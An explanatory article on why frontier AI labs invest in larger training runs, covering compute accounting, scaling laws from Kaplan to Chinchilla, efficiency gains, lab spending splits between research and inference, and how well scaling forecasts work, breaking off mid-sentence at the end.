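# Why leading AI labs scale up models and training data, and what they trade for speed

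## Two ways to build a better AI model

A company can build a more capable AI model by using more computation to train it, or by finding a method that gets more out of each unit of computation. Using more computation means training a larger model on more text, which requires more chips, electricity and money. Finding a better method requires research into model designs, training procedures and data. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The public knows them mostly for their spending.

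The computation used to train AI models has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends in the field. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, and the rest from better hardware. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers rather than building bigger models. Why do labs spend so much on scale if a better method could deliver the same improvement for less? And do they really neglect efficiency?

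### From text to a working model

These models are mostly large language models. Each is a network of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters, and training means finding good values for them.

Before training, the developer splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Current models train on more than a thousand times as much text.

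The first and usually longest stage is pre-training. The model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.3. Averaged over many tokens, the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. For each batch of text, the training program calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, then makes a small adjustment.

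After pre-training, a model is good at continuing text but much worse at answering questions or carrying out tasks. Post-training teaches it those skills. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek post-trained its open model. The company first trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding, following instructions and other domains. Each specialist learned from high-quality examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and the training program rewards the better ones. DeepSeek then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' skills.

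Inference means running the finished model to answer a user or do a task. The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only part of the computation a lab devotes to research.

### Counting the computation

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on two numbers. To process one token, a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, the calculation of how the loss would change if each parameter changed a little, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. Adding the two, Kaplan and colleagues arrived at the approximation that the field still uses:

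training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 100 billion parameters and a training set of 2 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer trains on the same text twice, the figure doubles.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the group fills its database of models, uses the V100 in one worked example. This older Nvidia chip has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. At 30 per cent, a single V100 would need about a thousand years to train the 100-billion-parameter model, and ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly four hundred times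 as much as the 100-billion-parameter model would need.

The formula also shows that developers can scale up parameters or tokens, and Pearce and Song point out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) that a fixed compute budget forces a trade between them. The same 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP could train a model with 200 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, or one with 50 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The two models would differ in quality, and developers choose between such options using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict the loss from parameters, data or training compute.

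The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which can be far fewer than its total. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network contains many sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion for any one token. With 33 trillion tokens of pre-training text, that comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a figure about 33 times as high.

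Even the correct figure is approximate. It covers only pre-training and leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the tokens before it, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could safely omit that computation because their models processed 1,024 tokens at a time, but DeepSeek-V4 can process a million.

### Efficiency gains and effective compute

To compare better methods with bigger budgets, researchers measure both in compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) call one method two times better than another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. The efficiency gain is then a factor of two.

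*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines efficiency gains more exactly. If an old method needs compute C to reach a certain performance and a new method needs C / f(C) to reach the same performance, the efficiency gain is f(C). The paper writes the gain as a function of C because it may differ between small and large training runs. If the gain grows with compute, the method is a scale-dependent improvement.

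Effective compute is the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. It tells a lab how much computation the old method would have needed to produce the same model. Here is the 100-billion-parameter example again, under the simplifying assumption that the gain stays the same at every scale:

| Choice | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency gain | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
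| Old method, original budget | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Old method, double the budget | 2.4 × 10^24 | 1 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Better method, original budget | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2 | 2.4 × 10^24 |
| Better method, double the budget | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2 | 4.8 × 10^24 |

Doubling the compute budget has the same effect as doubling efficiency, and a lab that does both gets four times the effective compute. A good discovery therefore makes every FLOP in the budget more useful, and the lab with the most FLOP gains the most in absolute terms. A twofold efficiency gain is equivalent to an extra 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the developer in the example, and an extra 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a developer working at the scale of Grok 4.

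A pair of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI shows the multiplication at work. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which the formula turns into about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its successor, the subject of *Kimi K3* (2026), has 104 billion active parameters, and Moonshot puts the improvement in "scaling efficiency" over K2 at about 2.5-fold. On K2's training set, K3 would need 3.25 times the compute of its predecessor because of its size. Multiply by 2.5 and the effective compute comes to about eight times K2's. (That is an illustration on equal data, not an estimate of K3's actual training bill.)

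Models become more efficient through better data as well as better algorithms, so Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls the growth of these efficiency gains over time "software progress" rather than the more common "algorithmic progress". For example, Ho compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. OpenAI trained both with the same amount of compute, so extra training compute cannot explain why the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects.

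This arithmetic is simplified, partly because the gains from separate discoveries do not always multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time, and the product of the individual gains was 21.7. When they combined the improvements in one model, they measured a gain of 7.9.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, is a more awkward case. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho cites, kept 97 per cent of the capability of its larger teacher, BERT, for about 3 per cent of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Ho also objects that distillation gives a lab a smaller copy of what it already has, and does not let it use its largest budget to build a model better than its best one. The gain is therefore worth much less than thirtyfold to a lab trying to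 build a more capable model than any that exists.

### Three meanings of efficiency

So far, "efficiency" has meant reaching the same performance with less training compute. People also use the word for using less compute at inference and for learning from less data, and a method can improve one kind of efficiency without improving the others much.

More efficient inference makes a trained model cheaper to run. Generating a token needs no backward pass, so a 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, plus the computation needed to attend to earlier text. DeepSeek cut that extra computation sharply in V4. When a text is already a million tokens long, the larger V4 model needs only 27 per cent of the computation per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, and 10 per cent of the memory for storing information about earlier text, even though it activates more parameters. These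 savings matter a great deal for long documents, but they did not make V4 cheap to train, as the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP above suggest.

The Kimi team used the term "token efficiency" for learning from less data. For K2, the team modified the optimizer, the rule that sets how much to adjust each parameter, to help the model learn more from each token without making training unstable. The team did this because good human-written text is running short, and a lab cannot simply order more of it, as it can with chips.

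Saving data can even require more computation. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss. A lab that is short of text can therefore compensate with a bigger model, but each token then takes more computation to process. To distinguish savings in data from savings in computation, Ho and colleagues define effective parameters and effective data alongside effective compute. If a new method makes 1 trillion tokens as useful as 2 trillion were before, effective data doubles. Effective compute doubles too, because its formula multiplies parameters by tokens. A method that gets more from each parameter raises effective compute in the same way, by increasing effective parameters.

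### What the labs actually do

Labs do both, so they must decide how much to put into scale and how much into better methods, and when to stop looking for improvements and start the large run. Kimi K3 is a clear example of doing both. Its gain of about 2.5 over K2 came in a model with 2.8 trillion total parameters, and the announcement by Kimi (2026) presents the new design as a way to keep scaling. The announcement also reports that Kimi models had been the largest open models for nine of the previous twelve months.

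The big American companies work on methods too. Josh You of Epoch AI told the news site Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that they are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find the best training recipes. The same article cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, as saying that a lab wants to be sure of its method before it commits to a long and expensive pre-training run. xAI may have committed to Grok 4's run too early. It pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked their algorithmic improvements, though nobody outside the companies can compare the recipes directly.

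A new model doesn't always take a larger training run than the last. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model.

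## Where AI labs spend their computing budgets

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Training GPT-4.5 probably cost a few hundred million dollars of that, so even a very large training run accounted for only a small part of the total.

Epoch AI worked out how OpenAI spent its computing budget, using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training, $2 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combines them into one figure for the year's research compute, $5 billion. This covers all the computing OpenAI used to develop models rather than to serve customers. The final training runs of the models it released cost roughly $500 million, or a tenth of the $5 billion.

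### Checking the estimate for OpenAI

Both halves of this fraction are uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the low figures gives about $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives about $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute. For the other models, such as GPT-4o and the video generator Sora Turbo, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars.

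The $5 billion figure is uncertain. The investor documents date from September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. They also spread the cost of research compute over "multiple years", with $1 billion falling in 2024. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading it over two years, so it doubled that figure to estimate what the company actually spent. If OpenAI was using three years, research compute comes to $6 billion and the share for final training runs falls to about 8 per cent. None of these adjustments makes final training runs the main expense.

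### Two more companies

OpenAI's spending in 2024 may not be typical of other labs or other years. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those disclosures with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. They included models released up to one quarter after the spending period, because companies pay for a model's development some months before releasing it.

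To turn training compute into money, Denain and Wu used this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours. The 100-billion-parameter model from the previous section needs 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The H800, the Nvidia chip that Denain and Wu assumed, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 25 per cent utilisation, the run takes about 1.35 million chip-hours and costs $2.7 million at $2 an hour. Neither company discloses its utilisation or what it pays per hour, so Denain and Wu considered utilisation of roughly 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and prices of $1.50 to $3. Across those ranges, training the same model could cost from $1.4 million to $6.7 million.

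Their central estimates were:

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent. That figure is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu could not remove the experiments behind Hailuo from the total. The full-year total of $141 million may itself be too low, since a separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone. If so, the share for final runs was below 22.6 per cent. Z.ai's share may also be too high, since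 its disclosed total covers computing services bought from other companies but not the hardware it owns.

More generally, these figures are shares of spending, not of operations performed. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a long training run does, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug and machines wait between runs. If final runs took 10 per cent of the money and experiments kept chips half as busy as final runs did, final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the operations, still a minority.

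Denain and Wu also asked whether companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by copying what works elsewhere. If so, they should spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax seems to fit this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to imitate it. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they can't answer the question. They do support a more modest conclusion in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, whatever they learn from their rivals.

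### What the other spending buys

Much of the remainder goes to trial runs. To test a change to the model's design, researchers train one small model with the change and one without it, then compare the losses. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what the 100-billion-parameter model needs. But these runs add up, because a lab has many ideas to test, most of them in several versions.

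A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the lab repeats its promising tests at larger sizes. These tests are far more expensive. Ten trials at a tenth of the final run's compute use as much compute as the final run. Some of the larger tests, which developers call "derisking runs", check whether the whole recipe will work instead of testing a single change. Epoch AI left these runs out of its estimate of OpenAI's final training costs.

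Labs also use compute to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model instead of a person. To write a trillion tokens, the 100-billion-parameter model would need 2 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the compute used to train it. The lab may then discard much of the text, or regenerate it later with a better model.

Finally, labs train models that they never release. Some are failures, and others are used inside the company, for example to train a smaller model that customers will use. It is not always clear where to count the training of such models. One could reasonably count the training of DeepSeek's specialist models as part of V4's final run or as part of the work leading up to it.

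Outsiders cannot tell how much of this computing goes to the search for efficiency. The companies' published totals don't separate tests of better optimizers from failed attempts at bigger models, and many experiments serve both purposes. A series of small runs, for example, might show which of two designs learns faster and also how large the next model should be. So it would be wrong to read the OpenAI estimate as 10 per cent for scale and 90 per cent for better methods.

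OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion of its 2024 research compute budget on work other than final training runs. If only 11 per cent of that went to finding more efficient methods, OpenAI spent as much on finding them as on all its final training runs.

### Research and inference since 2024

Computing budgets have grown several-fold since then, and serving customers takes up a good part of them. The best available figures for the split between research and inference come from Epoch AI, mostly by way of press reports for the American companies and stock-exchange documents for the Chinese ones:

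| Company | Period | Research compute | Inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | – | – | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai had little revenue and few customers to serve, so nearly all its computing went to research. At OpenAI, the research share fell as its products grew. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that research took half of OpenAI's computing budget in 2025, and that the company has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 budget. These figures imply a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, including about $8 billion for research.

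OpenAI's 2025 accounts, as reported in the press, give a rough check on that total. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and paid close to half of that, or roughly $17 billion, to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. The match may be partly luck, since OpenAI also buys computing from other suppliers and may pay Microsoft for other things.

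Epoch AI called its 2025 split for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". It took the $4.1 billion for research from a press report on training costs and worked out the $2.7 billion for inference from a reported profit margin. Anthropic has since filed accounts with the US securities regulator as part of its stock-market listing, and they make the total more believable, though not the division between research and inference. Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to an account of the filing by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. To reach Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion, it would have had to spend $2.4 billion in the last quarter, which is plausible because it had spent about $2 billion in the quarter before.

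Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the third quarter's $9.9 billion was 58 per cent of revenue. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Anthropic has commitments of more than $895 billion for the coming years, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*.

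Anthropic's computing power has probably not grown as fast as its spending on computing. About $5 billion of the $9.9 billion it spent in the third quarter was for short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones for comparable chips. The total also does not show how much went to research. If research took half, as it did at OpenAI in 2025, Anthropic spent about as much on research in those three months as OpenAI did in all of 2024.

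For labs inside larger companies, even the totals are hard to establish. Google and Meta own large numbers of chips but use many of them for other products or rent them out. Epoch AI therefore estimates the computing power each lab uses for research and inference combined, measured as the equivalent number of H100 chips. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may well have had more than OpenAI.

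The line between research and inference is also becoming less clear, because the labs' own researchers now use a lot of inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A lab could count that computing as research even though the chips do the same work as when they serve a customer.

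### Do labs neglect better methods?

Research is one of the main things AI labs spend their computing budgets on, so a large computing bill is poor evidence that a lab neglects it. Small trials, larger tests and synthetic data all need chips, often the same ones the lab later uses for a final training run. OpenAI put about a tenth of its 2024 research compute into final runs. It could have put in far more if it had only wanted to train the biggest models it could with the methods it already had.

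Final runs may have taken a larger share since then, but no comparable estimate exists for OpenAI's spending in 2025. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute that year. For spending on everything else to fall below its 2024 level, final runs would have had to take nearly $4 billion, about eight times as much as in 2024. That seems unlikely, because GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

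Some of these experiments are only preparation for the next big model, and the spending figures can't show how many. They also can't show whether labs test enough radically new ideas or mostly refine the methods they have. But they do rule out the idea that labs spend nearly everything on larger models and leave better methods to others. Labs have been scaling up their experiments along with their models, and a lab with another billion dollars of computing has to decide how much of it to use for each.

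## Why larger models and training sets are a predictable investment

Before a lab invests in a larger training run, it can estimate the result. It trains a series of small models, fits a curve to their losses and extends the curve to the planned size. Research into better methods offers no such forecast and may find nothing. Much of the case for scale therefore depends on how reliably these curves, called scaling laws, predict the results of larger runs.

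### The first curves

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in model size: each doubling of the parameters cut it by about 5 per cent, as long as the model had enough text to learn from. Training compute followed the same pattern. When the researchers chose the best model size for each compute budget, ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11 per cent, and the trend held across eight orders of magnitude.

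The shape of the network seemed to matter much less. When the researchers changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed only slightly. In one comparison, two models of very different shapes had losses within 3 per cent of each other. But if the loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, a lab needs about 1.8 times the compute to make up a 3 per cent difference.

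The same experiments suggested how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a lab with ten times the compute would make its model about 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

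### Why Chinchilla disagreed

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained models of each size for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
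- They fixed nine compute budgets and tried many model sizes within each. A model that is too small cannot learn enough, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the losses form a valley with the best size at the bottom.
- They fitted a single formula for the loss to all the runs.

All three methods suggested increasing parameters and tokens at about the same rate. A lab with ten times the compute would therefore multiply both by roughly 3.2.

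To test this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion). Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the test's 57 subjects. Correcting a scaling law had led to a better split of compute between parameters and data, which was in effect an efficiency gain.

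Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the Kaplan team's earlier study had mishandled the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate as training goes on. The Kaplan team had used one long schedule for every run, so the shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounted for little of the gap. They reproduced the Kaplan result and then corrected one thing at a time. These are their results on a large collection of web text:

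| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the Kaplan study | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no learning-rate decay | 0.50 |

The last layer of a model turns its internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This step accounts for most of the computation in the smallest models but only a small part in large ones, so leaving it out distorts the trend. The Kaplan team gave every model an equally long warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises to its full value. Small models had to train on extra text just to get past it, which made the need for text seem to grow more slowly with model size than it does.

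In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song traced most of the gap to a related cause. The Kaplan team did not count embedding parameters, which represent the tokens of the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves with a true exponent of about 0.5. When they analysed these curves with the Kaplan team's counting method and range of model sizes, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the Kaplan team's original 0.73.

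A curve that fits small models very well can still lead to bad decisions about large ones. Kaplan and colleagues correctly predicted that the loss would keep falling, but for two years labs built models that were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

The Chinchilla study also contained an error. Its third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model as large as Chinchilla, but the team had used 20, in line with its other two methods. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph, refitted the formula and got about 20 tokens per parameter. The original team had rounded its published numbers too much, and its fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. The original paper's margin of error was one clue, because a margin that small would have required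 some 600,000 training runs.

### What ten times the compute buys

The Chinchilla formula is:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited training text, because nobody can predict perfectly what a person will write next. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training text. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658.

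Take the model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens from the first section. Raising 100 billion to the power 0.3478 gives about 6,700, so the penalty for model size is 482.01 ÷ 6,700, or 0.072. Raising 2 trillion to the power 0.3658 gives about 31,600, and the penalty for data is 2,085.43 ÷ 31,600, or 0.066. The table shows what happens when the lab multiplies its compute by ten, and then by ten again, while keeping 20 tokens per parameter:

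| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.0720 | 0.0660 | 1.9552 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 316 billion | 6.3 trillion | 0.0482 | 0.0433 | 1.9087 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.0323 | 0.0284 | 1.8779 |

The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.046, or 2.4 per cent, and the second lowers it by 0.031. Each removes about a third of the remaining loss above E.

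The Kaplan law predicts an 11 per cent fall in loss for the same increase. It has no term for unavoidable loss, so its curve keeps falling at the same rate towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend would have to level off. Pearce and Song recommend including such a term in future studies.

These exact figures are uncertain. The original, unrounded Chinchilla constants give a fall of 0.060 for the first tenfold increase instead of 0.046, though both fits describe the same experiments. The example also lies far outside most of the data, as the largest of the nine fixed budgets was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, 1/400 of the compute in the first row. Still, both fits predict a small fall in loss.

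### Forecasts of real training runs

OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that a run of that size is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company developed training methods that behaved the same way at every scale. It fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any of its results, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss very accurately on some of the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

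That is a large extrapolation, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or data. Companies are also more likely to publish a forecast that came true than one that failed.

A more open test came from Marin, a project that publishes its models and training data. marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, which documents one model in the project's Delphi series, describes a forecast that the team registered in advance for the largest Delphi run, with 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and about 10^23 FLOP. Using 300 times less compute than that run, the team predicted its final loss to within 0.2 per cent. On a loss of about 2, that would be an error of 0.004. This is less than a tenth of the gain in the worked example, so the forecast was accurate enough to be useful even though the gains from scale are small.

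Others have had less success. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey which found that scaling-law estimates are hard to reproduce and that those from small models are unreliable. The two successes probably owe a lot to having one team control the whole recipe and keep it consistent from the smallest model to the largest. A lab that changes its design or data while scaling up has less reason to trust its predictions. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on practical experience of training models, warns that scaling is harder than just making the model bigger and adding compute.

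Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a new version and compares it with Chinchilla's on several sets of training runs. In one test, with both formulas fitted to a restricted set of runs, the new version cut the error on the most distant predictions from 9.8 to 1.6. With the full set, the two errors were nearly equal, at 2.5 and 2.3.

### From loss to useful abilities

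Customers pay for abilities such as writing a working program or answering a legal question, which are harder to forecast than a model's loss.

OpenAI tried to predict how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Most of the forecasts were good, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method works only for problems that the smaller models sometimes solve, because if they always fail there is no trend to extrapolate. It therefore can't forecast entirely new abilities, which are often what a lab most wants to predict.

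Extrapolating from earlier models sometimes even predicts a change in the wrong direction. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, a series of OpenAI's earlier models had done worse with size, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) finds that multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong answer 0.25, while a larger model gives the same two answers 0.35 and 0.40. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster also needs to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change with scale.

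The Marin team forecasts test scores in two steps to get around some of these difficulties. Its models trained with less than about 10^21 FLOP score close to chance on the tests, but the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly as compute increases. The team first predicts those probabilities, then converts them into a test score using an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. This lets it forecast a score while its own small models still score close to chance, provided that the curve also fits its models.

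### Is post-training predictable too?

Most of the evidence so far concerns pre-training. Labs now also spend heavily on the reinforcement learning that follows it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) looking for a scaling law for this stage. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, and found that it followed an S-shaped curve:

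pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

When compute reaches the midpoint, the model has made half the total gain it can make with that recipe. After that, further doublings of compute eventually bring smaller and smaller gains, until the pass rate levels off near the ceiling.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and the results stayed close to it when they continued to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours, and the results followed it to 45,000. These forecasts extend to two or three times the compute used to fit the curve, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extended to ten thousand times. They also extend a run already under way, so the lab must pay for much of the run before it can forecast the rest.

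The ceiling on performance depends on the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues ran the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from a pass rate of 0.52 to 0.61. No amount of extra compute would have made up that difference under the old recipe. A lab can therefore also use a scaling law to see when it should look for a better method before spending more on compute.

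More recent work makes the shape of the curve less certain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared how well scores fit an S-shaped curve and a straight line, on which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. The scores of a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, but those of a model trained on mathematics and code levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated them. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning, and scores on single tests were more erratic than the average across tests.

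A lab has to divide its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it would ideally forecast the results of both together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint law that links a model's size and training data to its later progress in reinforcement learning. To test the law, the researchers left out all models of one size and predicted their results from the others. The largest model they measured had 680 million parameters, so the law is promising but not yet established for models of the size labs release.

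### A sure doubling or a long shot

Predictability is valuable when a lab has a lot to lose from a failed project. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has called scaling a low-risk way for companies to invest.

Suppose a lab can spend the same money on doubling its training compute or on a research project with a 20 per cent chance of a tenfold efficiency gain and an 80 per cent chance of no gain. On average, the project multiplies effective compute by 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, which looks better than the factor of 2 from doubling compute.

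If capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, every doubling adds the same amount, which we can call one step. The larger run adds one step for certain. The project has a 20 per cent chance of a tenfold gain, which would add log₂(10) = 3.32 steps, so it adds 0.2 × 3.32 = 0.66 steps on average. The larger run is now the better choice, and the project would need a chance of success of 1 ÷ 3.32, or about 30 per cent, to match it.

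The answer depends on what the lab wants to maximise:

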